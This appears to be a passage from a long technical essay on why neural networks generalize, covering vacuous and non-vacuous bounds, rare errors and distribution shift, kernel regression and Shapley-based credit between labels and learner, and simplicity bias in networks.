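Guarantees based on the size of the class are too weak to be useful for most modern networks. A network with a million weights stored as 64-bit numbers, which is small by current standards, can represent up to 2 to the power of 64 million functions. For an error of 1 per cent, the formula requires about 4.4 billion labels. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, has 60,000, and with that many the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below about 74,000 per cent. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*, because an error rate can never exceed 100 per cent. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that these models have an immense number of parameters for the amount of data.

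The formula gives a number of labels that is enough even for the worst labeller and the least helpful choice among the functions that fit the labels. Real training may need far fewer, so a network may generalize well even when its bound is vacuous.

One way to get a tighter bound is to stop treating all functions alike. The derivation above allowed each function in *H* an equal share of the total failure probability *δ*. Wilson discusses bounds that divide it according to a prior *P*(*h*), which someone must fix before seeing the labels. The term ln|*H*| then becomes ln(1/*P*(*h*)), where *h* is the function the learner returns. If the prior halves with every extra bit in a function's description, a function with a 100-bit description that fits every label has the same guarantee as before: 7,392 labels for an error of at most 1 per cent. The class can now be infinite. But the ranking of functions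 has come back in, because the guarantee is strong only if the learner returns a function with a short description. (Why training should favour such functions is a separate problem.)

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to a language model with four billion parameters. Programs rather than people checked the model's answers to mathematics, programming, general-knowledge and database questions. Ordinary fine-tuning changed too many numbers and gave a vacuous bound, so they trained a second copy to imitate the fine-tuned one while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The second copy's changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible, and it kept 84–97 per cent of the first copy's accuracy. The bound guaranteed an accuracy within 6–11 per cent of the measured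 accuracy and 9–51 per cent above that of the model before fine-tuning.

This is an advance on bounds in the thousands of per cent, but it applies to the compressed copy, not the model an engineer would normally deploy. The bound also counts only the description of the changes, so it assumes the original model was fixed before anyone drew the questions. That is hard to verify when some of the questions come from public datasets that may have been in the original model's pretraining data.

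A "non-vacuous" bound can still be quite weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the prediction loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model (lower is better). Random guessing would score 15.62, and the model's measured loss was 7.37. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11, which is worse than guessing.

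Bazinet and colleagues got much tighter bounds for image classifiers without counting functions. In their most successful version, they trained a second network on a random part of the labelled data and tested it on labelled images it had not seen. They then measured how often it disagreed with the target network on a separate set of images, without using their labels. On handwritten digits, this showed with 99 per cent confidence that the target network's error rate was at most 1.79 per cent; its measured error was 0.50 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 17.36 and 5.84 per cent. An older kind of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave about 300 million per cent for the digits and 4 × 10²¹ per cent for CIFAR-10.

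Engineers who only want to know how often one finished model departs from the labeller can test it on randomly chosen labelled cases held back from training. Since they are testing a single function, |*H*| is 1 and ln|*H*| is zero. If the model gets all 461 held-back cases right, they can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that it differs from the labeller on at most 1 per cent of D\*, however many parameters it has. If they try 1,000 models on the same cases and keep one that makes no mistakes, |*H*| is 1,000 and they need 1,152 cases for the same guarantee.

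So anyone with a random sample of the labeller's answers can check the average reading of Christiano's claim for a particular model, without a theory of why large networks generalize. Such a theory is needed to explain why the model passes the check, or to predict before training that it will.

### Errors too rare to show up in training

A 1 per cent error rate may be harmless when a model is identifying dog breeds, but some mistakes are so serious that even one is unacceptable. In the 2020 thread, Kokotajlo gave the example of a model trained on *N* human answers that gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10*N*, and then has to answer 10*N* more questions from the same pool.

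Let *N* be 1,000, so the error rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance that no catastrophic answer appears in 1,000 training cases is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The chance that at least one appears in the next 10,000 cases, during deployment, is about 0.63. Multiplying the two gives about a 57 per cent chance that the model gives no catastrophic answer in training and then gives at least one in deployment. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows an error rate of up to 1 per cent, because the model's error rate is only 0.01 per cent.

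More labels help, but slowly. The engineers need about 46,000 random labels to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing an error this rare even once. To be 99 per cent sure that 10,000 uses will pass without a failure, they need an error rate of about one in a million, and testing for that rate takes about 4.6 million correct answers in a row. Having people answer the 10,000 questions themselves would be much less work.

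Giving serious mistakes more weight in the average doesn't solve this problem. In the formula for classes without a perfect function, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the largest possible loss, so counting a catastrophe as 1,000 ordinary mistakes would require a million times as many labels for the same precision. Christiano hoped that some generalization of adversarial training could deal with the problem. In adversarial training, engineers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them, instead of waiting for random sampling to find them.

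### When the inputs change

Every figure so far depends on the model's inputs coming from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose that photographs taken at night make up 0.5 per cent of D\*, and that the model gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 0.5 per cent, which is within a 1 per cent guarantee. Then the company starts selling the program to owners of doorbell cameras, and half of the new photographs are taken at night. Night photographs now add 50 percentage points to the same model's error rate, instead of 0.5.

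In general, if no kind of input becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in D\*, the error rate grows by a factor of at most *w*. Here *w* is 100, and the error rate grows by the full factor because the inputs that became more common are exactly the ones the model gets wrong. If a new kind of input never occurred in D\*, no value of *w* is large enough, and the old guarantee doesn't limit the error rate on that input.

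A shift can also make two models that looked equally good disagree more often. The 2*ε* limit on their disagreement is multiplied by the same factor, so two architectures that agree on 98 per cent of D\* could disagree on every photograph from a new source if that source consists of the 2 per cent on which they already differed.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail under a shift unless someone has labelled data from the new source. If they have such data and chose the model without looking at it, the guarantee holds again. They no longer need to count the model's description length, and the uncertainty depends on the size of the new sample. A large shift takes few labels to detect. A model that is wrong on half of the new photographs has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten random ones right. But somebody has to suspect that the inputs have changed, or check routinely,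 and by then the model may have been in use on doorbell photographs for months.

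## Whether a prediction can be divided between labels and learner

A model's prediction on a kind of input that nobody labelled depends on both the existing labels and the learner. It would be useful to know how much each contributes, ideally as a percentage. Kernel ridge regression, an older and simpler method than a neural network, is a good place to look for such a figure because a single formula contains everything the labels and the learner contribute.

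### A formula that contains both contributions

The method needs a *kernel*, a function *k(x, x′)* that measures how alike two inputs are. An engineer chooses it before seeing any labels. As Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, write it, the prediction for a new input *x* is

*f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y*

Here *y* is the list of labels and *X* is the list of labelled inputs. The row *k(x, X)* holds the similarity of the new input to each labelled input, and the table *K* holds the similarities of the labelled inputs to each other. *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty *λ* stops the model from fitting every label exactly. Multiplying out everything in front of *y* gives one weight per label. These weights don't depend on the labels, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the labels.

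Suppose someone sorts blocks into those to keep (+1) and those to throw away (−1). Shape is +1 for round and −1 for square, and colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The person keeps a round red block, (1, 1), and throws away a square blue one, (−1, −1). The kernel for two blocks is 3 times the product of their shapes plus 1 times the product of their colours, and *λ* is 1.

Each labelled block has a likeness of 4 to itself and −4 to the other, so *K + λI* has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Its inverse has rows (5/9, 4/9) and (4/9, 5/9). A new block is round and blue, (1, −1). Its likeness is 3 − 1 = 2 to the round red block and −3 + 1 = −2 to the square blue one. Multiplying the row (2, −2) by the inverse gives the two labels weights of 2/9 and −2/9. The prediction is therefore 2/9 × 1 + (−2/9) × (−1) = 4/9, which favours keeping the block.

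Swapping the 3 and the 1 makes colour count for more than shape. The weights become −2/9 and 2/9, and the prediction for the new block is −4/9, so this learner would throw it away. Both learners give exactly 8/9 and −8/9 on the two labelled blocks, so the labels cannot explain why one would keep the new block and the other would not. But if the person had reversed both labels, each learner would have reversed its prediction too.

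### Very wide networks

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that a neural network's training follows a kernel, even though nobody writes one into the network. A training step that changes the network's output at *x′* usually changes its output at *x* too, because both outputs depend on the same weights. The neural tangent kernel measures this link. For each weight, it multiplies the rate at which the output at *x* changes with that weight by the same rate at *x′*, then adds up the products.

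In an ordinary network, this kernel varies with the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function and stops changing during training. That function depends only on the network's depth, the rule each unit applies to its input, and the spread of the starting weights. Training such a network to fit its labels under squared error produces predictions that follow the formula above with *λ* close to zero.

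An untrained wide network already computes some random function *f₀*, and training adds a correction to it, so the final prediction is *f₀(x) + k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X))*. Labels of zero therefore give a prediction of *f₀(x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)*, rather than zero as in the blocks example. This remainder averages zero over many random starts but usually isn't zero for any particular one. It is random noise from the starting function, and it is the only part of the prediction that one can credit to the learner alone.

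### How far a set of labels goes

The kernel also determines how many labels a task needs. Every kernel has a set of basic functions called eigenfunctions, and each one has an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the kernel weights it. If all four kinds of block are equally common, shape and colour are both eigenfunctions of the first kernel, with eigenvalues of 3 and 1 respectively.

In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) derived a formula for the average error of such learners. As labels are added, the learner first fits functions with large eigenvalues, so a task made up mostly of those functions needs few labels. They checked this on handwritten digits, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Error fell faster when the task was to tell 0 from 1 than when it was to tell 8 from 9. The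 eigenvalues were very similar in the two cases, and nothing suggests that the 8s and 9s were labelled less accurately, but more of the 0-or-1 task lay in the functions with the largest eigenvalues.

Any part of a labeller's judgement that lies in functions with an eigenvalue of zero has the same effect on the learner as random mistakes in the labels. For example, neither block kernel can learn to keep round red and square blue blocks and discard the other two kinds, however many labels it gets.

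Simon and colleagues describe the kernel as dividing a limited amount of learnability among functions. They define the *learnability* of a target function as the average product of the target and the function the learner returns. For an eigenfunction, it ranges from 0 (the learner picks up nothing) to 1. The total learnability of a complete set of orthogonal (uncorrelated) functions cannot exceed the number of labels, whatever the kernel, and it equals that number when *λ* is zero and no labelled input is redundant. With the two labelled blocks, the first kernel gives shape a learnability of 2/3 and colour 2/9, and the second kernel swaps these figures. The total is 8/9 with either kernel, well below the limit of 2, mainly because the two blocks are exact opposites, so the second label gives these learners little new information.

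This result is sharper than Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem because it averages over one set of basic functions instead of every possible function. It also suggests that the labels set how much the model can learn in total, while the kernel determines how that total is divided among the functions. The total depends only on the number of labels and would be the same if people had written them at random, so it can't measure how much of a prediction comes from human judgement.

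### When labels change the kernel

A fixed kernel makes it easy to separate the contributions of the labels and the learner, but it leaves out much of what ordinary networks do. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result, and that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Networks often train in the rich, or feature-learning, regime, where their internal representations change. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the effective kernel then moves towards the target function, which can greatly reduce the number of labels needed if the starting kernel suits the task badly.

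The formula can still hold after this change. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived kernels for infinitely wide networks that do learn features. They also trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. An adapted kernel closely matched the network's predictions on new images when training included a penalty on large weights, but not when the penalty was removed.

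An adapted kernel, however, depends on *y*, so the labels now enter the formula twice. Suppose that training on people's answers about many blocks leads a network to rely less on shape and more on colour. The labels and the learner's training procedure produce this change together, since different labels would have led to a different kernel, and so would a different network trained on the same labels. Someone who applied the formula to the finished network would see a kernel that gives more weight to colour and might attribute this to the learner alone.

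*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) describes a two-layer network trained on labels in two stages. First, a single noisy training step on one batch of labelled examples adjusts the hidden units. Some units then count features that are missing from all of a few positive examples. In the second stage, the hidden units stay fixed and further labels set only the output weights. Considered alone, the second stage is a learner with fixed features, but its features were learned from the first batch of labels.

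The first stage greatly extends what the network can learn. Barzilai considers rules that return yes if at least one of *m* conditions holds, where each condition is a list of requirements on its own block of *m²* yes-or-no inputs. Any fixed set of features that can express every such rule must grow exponentially with *m*. The computation needed to train the network grows much more slowly, roughly exponentially in *m*²ᐟ³, for any distribution of inputs. The task is artificial and the advantage appears only when *m* is large, but the result proves that features learned from labels can do what no fixed set of feasible size could.

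### Crediting individual examples

Several methods divide a prediction among the training examples. Influence functions, an older statistical method, estimate how a prediction would change if one example counted slightly more or less. The usual estimate is *−∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z)*, where *∇f(x)* and *∇ℓ(z)* are the directions in weight space that most quickly raise the prediction and the error on example *z*, and *H* is the curvature of the total training error around the finished weights. This avoids retraining the model, but the estimate can be rough for large networks.

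Datamodels are a slower method. Engineers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for a chosen input. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this output based on which examples the subset contains, and they treat each example's coefficient as its credit for the output.

For the round blue block, the first kernel predicts 4/9 with both labelled blocks, 2/5 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Removing one block lowers the prediction by only 2/45, because the other can nearly replace it. The effects of removing each block separately add up to 4/45, a fifth of the prediction. A datamodel fitted to all four subsets gives each block a credit of 2/9, and these credits add up to the full 4/9.

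A datamodel can't assign any credit to the kernel, because all the models in the comparison have the same one. Its credits therefore don't show that the labels produced the whole prediction. Under the second kernel, all of these credits become negative, so the same person's decision about the round red block now counts against keeping the new block instead of in favour of it.

One can also study the learner while holding the labels fixed. Trained weights often stop short of the best possible fit, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a penalty that would exactly balance the remaining gradient of the training error. The first block learner ends with a weight of 2/3 on shape and 2/9 on colour, where the gradient is equally large for both. Relative to the size of each weight, the penalty must therefore be three times as steep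 for colour, which recovers the 3-to-1 preference in the kernel.

On real networks, Rudoler and colleagues recovered penalties they had put in themselves and estimated one that mimics dropout. The user has to propose the form of the penalty, and a good match doesn't prove that the form is right. The result describes what the learner prefers, which is often more informative than a share would be. (The preferences of ordinary finite networks have several sources, and no single kernel formula covers them.)

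### Measuring the learner's part in bits

In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a way to measure the inductive bias that a task needs. They ask what fraction of all the functions that fit the training data also do well on new cases. If that fraction is 1 in 1,024, the learner needs 10 bits of inductive bias, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Bits can be added, unlike the two parts of a kernel prediction, so they allow perhaps the most principled percentage available. In the 19-number example from Ebtekar and colleagues, there are 19¹⁹ possible functions, so picking out *f₁(x) = x* takes about 80.7 bits. The three labels supply 12.7 of these, or 16 per cent, and the learner has to supply the other 68. But someone who assumes the function is a straight line has only 361 candidates, and choosing among them takes 8.5 bits. The labels supply all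 of these, so their share is 100 per cent, although the labels and the function have not changed.

Estimates for real tasks depend just as heavily on the starting set. In 2023, Boopathy and colleagues estimated that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, requires about 10⁴¹ bits of inductive bias, relative to a vast set of functions limited only in how rapidly they can vary. Adding many more training images hardly changed the scale of this figure. The figure mostly reflects the size of the starting set, so it is weak evidence that labels contribute almost nothing. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not meant to be precise, and Boopathy (2023) explained in a talk on the work that if every function were allowed, nearly any problem would need infinitely many bits.

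*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number directly instead of calculating an upper limit. It found that CIFAR-10 needs 2,670 bits relative to functions drawn from a standard kernel, but only 327.3 relative to trained nine-layer networks. The paper also measures how much bias particular architectures supply. For AlexNet, an early image network, the figure on CIFAR-10 was zero, because typical networks in the starting set did at least as well. The 2023 method had given 2.7 × 10³² bits for the same architecture and images. Such figures may help to compare architectures within one starting set, but they cannot show in absolute terms how much of a model's behaviour comes from its learner.

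### Whether a percentage share exists

The blocks show why a share is so hard to pin down. Suppose the two labels are *t* and −*t*, and the kernel gives shape a weight of *a* and colour a weight of *b*. With *λ* at 1, the prediction for the round blue block is

*t × 2(a − b) / (2(a + b) + 1)*

The prediction is the product of *t*, which the labels provide, and a factor that the learner provides. It can't be divided into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height. If we measure each contribution by how much the prediction changes when we alter its source, the labels contribute 100 per cent, because setting them to zero removes the whole prediction. But the learner then contributes 200 per cent, because swapping the kernel's weights changes the prediction by 8/9, twice its size.

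The best argument for assigning shares uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings. Members join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add to the total. A member's share is their average credit over every possible joining order. The shares always add up to the total, and two members who make the same difference in every group get equal shares. Shapley proved that no other rule meets these two conditions and two similarly reasonable ones. Applying the rule to the labels and the learner removes the double counting.

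If a company has replaced both its labels and its learner and wants to know why the new model behaves differently, it can train all four combinations of old and new labels and learners. The old versions are an obvious baseline, and the Shapley shares divide the change between the two replacements.

For a single model, someone has to decide what it means for the learner to be absent. Labels of zero may be a fair stand-in for missing labels, but no prediction comes from a missing learner, so the calculation needs a reference kernel. The choice makes a very large difference to how the rule divides the first kernel's prediction of 4/9:

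| Reference labels | Reference kernel (shape : colour) | Labels' share | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 : 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Zero | 1 : 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Zero | 4 : 0 | 150% | −50% |
| Reversed | 2 : 2 | 100% | 0% |

With the 1 : 3 reference, for example, the labels change the prediction by −4/9 if added before the real kernel and by +4/9 if added after it, so their average credit is zero. All the kernels in the table give 8/9 and −8/9 on the labelled blocks, so we can't tell from the labels which reference is right.

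Equal weights are neutral only between shape and colour. One could also describe a block by its shape and by whether it is "matched", meaning round and red or square and blue. A kernel with weights of 2 on each of these predicts 4/5 for the round blue block, and using it as the reference makes the labels' share 140 per cent. The choice of baseline therefore raises Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, because it depends on which features are used to describe the blocks.

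The shares also depend on how finely one divides the causes. If removing any one of the labels, the architecture or the pretraining reduces a prediction to zero, Shapley's rule gives each a third. If one treats the architecture and pretraining as a single learner, the labels' share rises to half.

So a prediction has no single percentage split between labels and learner. Narrower questions do have definite answers, such as how much the prediction would change if the labels stayed the same and a particular new learner replaced the old one. More labels can make that change small. If the person throws away one round blue block and the engineers add it to the training data, the two kernels predict −0.65 and −0.86 for the next one. After ten such labels, they predict −0.96 and −0.98. Swapping the kernels then changes the prediction by 0.03, compared with 0.89 before any of these labels were added.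 Christiano's arrangement relies on this effect.

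## Where a neural network's preference among fitting functions comes from

In kernel regression, an engineer chooses the kernel, and we can work out from it which functions the learner prefers. Nobody specifies such a preference for an ordinary neural network, but the network must still have one, because a huge number of functions fit its labels and training returns only one of them.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

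Zhang and colleagues found that networks can fit random labels, so the hypothesis class can't be the source of this preference. AlexNet, for example, can reach 100 per cent accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images whether the labels are real or random.

Sterkenburg and colleagues use the random labels to show that training can reach too many functions for ordinary learning theory to explain the good results. If training could reach only a small part of what a network can represent, a sample of labels would probably expose any bad function in that part. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so any function gets about 90 per cent of fresh random labels wrong. In a small reachable set, a function that bad would also have made many mistakes on its training labels, but the function that training returned made almost none. Training can therefore reach functions that fit perfectly and predict no better than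 chance, yet it returns something better when the labels are real.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common techniques for discouraging complicated solutions: altering the training images, penalising large weights, and dropout. Accuracy on new images fell slightly but remained very good. This suggests that the networks' preference for good functions mostly did not come from anything engineers had added on purpose.

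### Weakening the preference

A more direct test would keep the labels and the hypothesis class the same and change only the preference. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this with a very small problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each input is a row of seven bits, and a function labels each of the 128 possible rows 0 or 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers picked a target function, used it to label 64 randomly chosen rows, trained a network until it fitted all of them, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit any such set of labels.

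Their network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all of the 2¹²⁸ functions. They defined the prior *P(f)* as the probability that the network computes the function *f* when its weights are drawn at random, as they are before training. To estimate it, they drew the weights 100 million times and counted how often each function came up.

To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 labels in a fixed order and used a compression method that counts the distinct patterns in the resulting string. A string that repeats 01 gets a low score, while one with no pattern can score nearly 180. With ordinary starting weights, *P(f)* fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, which researchers call a *simplicity bias*.

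The bias arises because many different weight settings produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. For example, if the constant added in the final unit outweighs its other inputs, the network gives every row the same label, and all the earlier weights can take almost any value. Far fewer settings produce a patternless list of 128 labels, because the weights must be set much more precisely.

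Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by increasing *σ*, the standard deviation of the starting weights. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights are large, the network can enter what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar rows often get unrelated labels. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, shows that every function becomes equally probable in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight spread. The study's own network did not reach that limit, but raising *σ* from 1 to 8 made the bias much weaker.

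The experiment compared three learners. The first picked at random among all the functions that fitted the 64 labels, and it got half of the remaining rows wrong on average, as the counting proof predicts. The other two were networks that had the same architecture and could represent the same functions, but differed in *σ*. On simple targets, the network with *σ* = 1 did far better than the random learner, and the network with *σ* = 8 did significantly worse than the network with *σ* = 1. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. By the no-free-lunch theorems, all three learners tie when averaged over every possible target, so worse results on other targets had to offset any advantage on simple ones.

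When fitted to labels from the same target, the *σ* = 1 network also usually returned a function simpler than the target, and the *σ* = 8 network a more complex one. In one test with 100 labelled rows, the researchers collected 10,000 samples. All the functions from the *σ* = 1 network had a complexity of about 70 or less, and all those from the *σ* = 8 network had a complexity of about 70 or more.

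In that test they also limited the hypothesis class directly, by discarding every function above a maximum complexity. The error of the learner that picks at random increased steadily as they raised the maximum. Raising it made little difference to the *σ* = 1 network once the class included the target, because the network hardly ever returned the extra functions.

### How the prior survives training

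Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function after seeing a set of labels *S*:

*P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)*

Here *P(S | f)* is 1 if *f* matches every label and 0 if it doesn't, and *P(S)* is the total prior probability of the functions that match. So the labels eliminate the functions that don't match and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. A fitting function that was a million times as probable as another before labeling is still a million times as probable afterwards.

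This describes a learner that draws random weights until it fits the labels. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, so the formula might not apply to them. To check, Mingard and colleagues used the prior to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, then trained networks from 1,000 random starts. The predictions matched the main trends for both values of *σ*, across different targets and numbers of labels. Mingard and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient descent mostly preserves a preference already present in the random network.

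The *σ* = 8 network did badly even though it still had a strong simplicity bias. Its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the probability of each function has to fall roughly as 2⁻ᴷ to cancel this growth.

An idealized calculation shows how much a preference for simple functions matters. Suppose there are exactly 2ᴷ functions at each complexity *K* from 0 to 127, and the prior of each is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Each complexity level then has a total probability of 1/128, so a target of complexity 20 has a prior of 2⁻²⁷. A function unrelated to the target matches 64 labels by luck with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the unrelated functions that fit have a combined prior of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The target is therefore about 137 billion times as probable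 as all of them together.

Now suppose the prior is proportional to 2⁻ᴷᐟ². A function with a complexity of 20 is still a trillion times as probable as one with a complexity of 100. But there are so many more functions with a complexity of 100 that, as a group, they are a trillion times as probable as those with a complexity of 20. After 64 labels, the lucky functions are together about 2,500 times as probable as the target. Both priors appear to strongly favour simple functions, but only the learner with the first prior would get the unlabelled rows right.

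The real networks behaved much like this. With *σ* = 1, the total probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, and with *σ* = 8 it was concentrated on the complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. They trained plain networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. When they randomized 25 or 50 per cent of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the network with the stronger simplicity bias lost some of its advantage. They couldn't calculate the full set of probabilities for images as they had for bits, so the explanation is less certain here.

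The study also addresses only what Mingard and colleagues call the first-order question of why large networks generalize at all. They leave open how much gradient descent adds, and they think optimizer biases beyond the simplicity bias of a random network probably matter a lot in recent large language models.

### Architecture or optimizer

The *volume hypothesis*, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the view that gradient descent does little more than find one of the common solutions. Every possible setting of a network's weights can be treated as a point in space. Among the points where the network fits all its labels, some give functions that generalize well and others give functions that don't. According to the hypothesis, the points that generalize well fill a much larger volume, so almost any way of finding a fit will probably reach one. The rival view is that gradient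 descent is biased toward good solutions that would otherwise be rare.

Whichever explanation is right, the preference comes from the learner, not the labeller. But the explanation affects how an engineer could change that preference. If most fitting weights give the same kind of function, changing the optimizer won't help much, and the engineer will have to change the architecture or the starting weights.

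One can test the volume hypothesis by guessing weights at random until a network fits its labels, then comparing it with a trained network. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a dispute over the results. Chiang and colleagues had reported that good generalization didn't require gradient descent. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks generalized worse than trained ones, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of starting weights and the scaling of the loss. In 2026, a group led by Yang used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how common different solutions were. In many of their models, the most common solutions generalized at least as well as carefully trained networks. Theoretical work on the question, including a 2025 study by Alexander and colleagues, has covered only simplified cases.

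Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training examples, because guessing takes far too long with more, while Yang's group had many. Perhaps both were right about their own conditions. To test this, Pakman and colleagues tried 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes.

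Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The number of possible networks is therefore finite, and in principle one could count how many reach each combination of training and test accuracy. There are far too many to count in practice, so the researchers estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, in runs that took up to 645 hours. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and records the new network's accuracy. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is, and it rejects more of the moves that lead to common combinations. Once it spends about the same time on every combination, the estimates are accurate up to a constant factor.

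They then found the most common test accuracy among only the networks that fitted every training label. A random guesser would almost certainly reach an accuracy close to this. The table compares it with the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent (GD), which uses all the training images at each step, and by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch.

| Images and network | 30 labels: random / GD / SGD | 300 labels: random / GD / SGD | 600 labels: random / GD / SGD |
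|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9% | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3% | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2% | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0% | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0% | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6% | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3% | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4% | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9% | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6% | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4% |
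| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0% | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9% | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8% |

Gradient training beats random sampling by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 labels and by 5 to 14 points with 600. As labels are added, the fitting networks' test accuracies also cluster more tightly around the most common value. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

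This plausibly reconciles the earlier results, but the table supports it less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The gap never closes, and in four of the twelve comparisons it widens slightly between 300 and 600 labels. Measuring the gap in percentage points can also mislead when both methods are improving. On MNIST, depending on the network, random sampling makes 1.6 to 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 labels and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. Measured by the ratio of mistakes, then, gradient descent's advantage grows. On Fashion-MNIST, it shrinks by either measure.

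These networks also differ greatly from ordinary ones, whose weights can take a continuous range of values and which often train on millions of examples. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to model large-scale training. Still, the idea that gradient descent is generally close to random sampling is hard to reconcile with the results for 30 labels, where the same labels and architecture gave 28.5 per cent accuracy with one method and 58.7 per cent with the other.

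The volume hypothesis also doesn't explain very much by itself. Whether a region of weights generalizes well depends on the true labels of the unseen images, so the size of the regions that generalize well doesn't depend on the network alone. Pakman and colleagues think it is better to start from the simplicity bias, which one can measure without knowing the task. That bias then explains why these regions are large when the task is simple.

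### Whether simplicity explains good generalization

A network's preference among fitting functions can be described in general terms using Wilson's soft inductive biases, which rank functions without excluding any. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that, on Wilson's account, reproducing what deep networks do requires only a flexible class of functions, training that achieves a good fit, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit.

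The recipe also explains why making a network larger often improves it. The simplest fitting function in a large class is at least as simple as the simplest one in any smaller class inside it, so the larger class is an advantage if simpler functions generalize better. Suppose some data points lie along an arc. A learner that can draw only straight segments has to zigzag through them, while one that can also draw curves may return the arc.

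Sterkenburg and colleagues object to that "if". Classical learning theory recommends a simple class of functions, meaning one that can't fit many different patterns of labels, and a theorem connects this property to good generalization. The functions in the class don't have to be simple, since the guarantee is just as good for a small class of very complicated functions. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the one function that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalization.

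They also doubt that a single function has a definite simplicity. As the critics of Solomonoff induction pointed out, a function that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Counting parameters doesn't settle how simple a function is either. Classifiers that label *x* positive when sin(*αx*) is above zero have only one parameter, *α*, but they can fit any labeling of arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

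When researchers call low weights, smoothness or a short description "simplicity", they make a particular assumption about the task sound like an accepted principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that no one has explained why these preferences are good ones, though they don't deny that networks have them.

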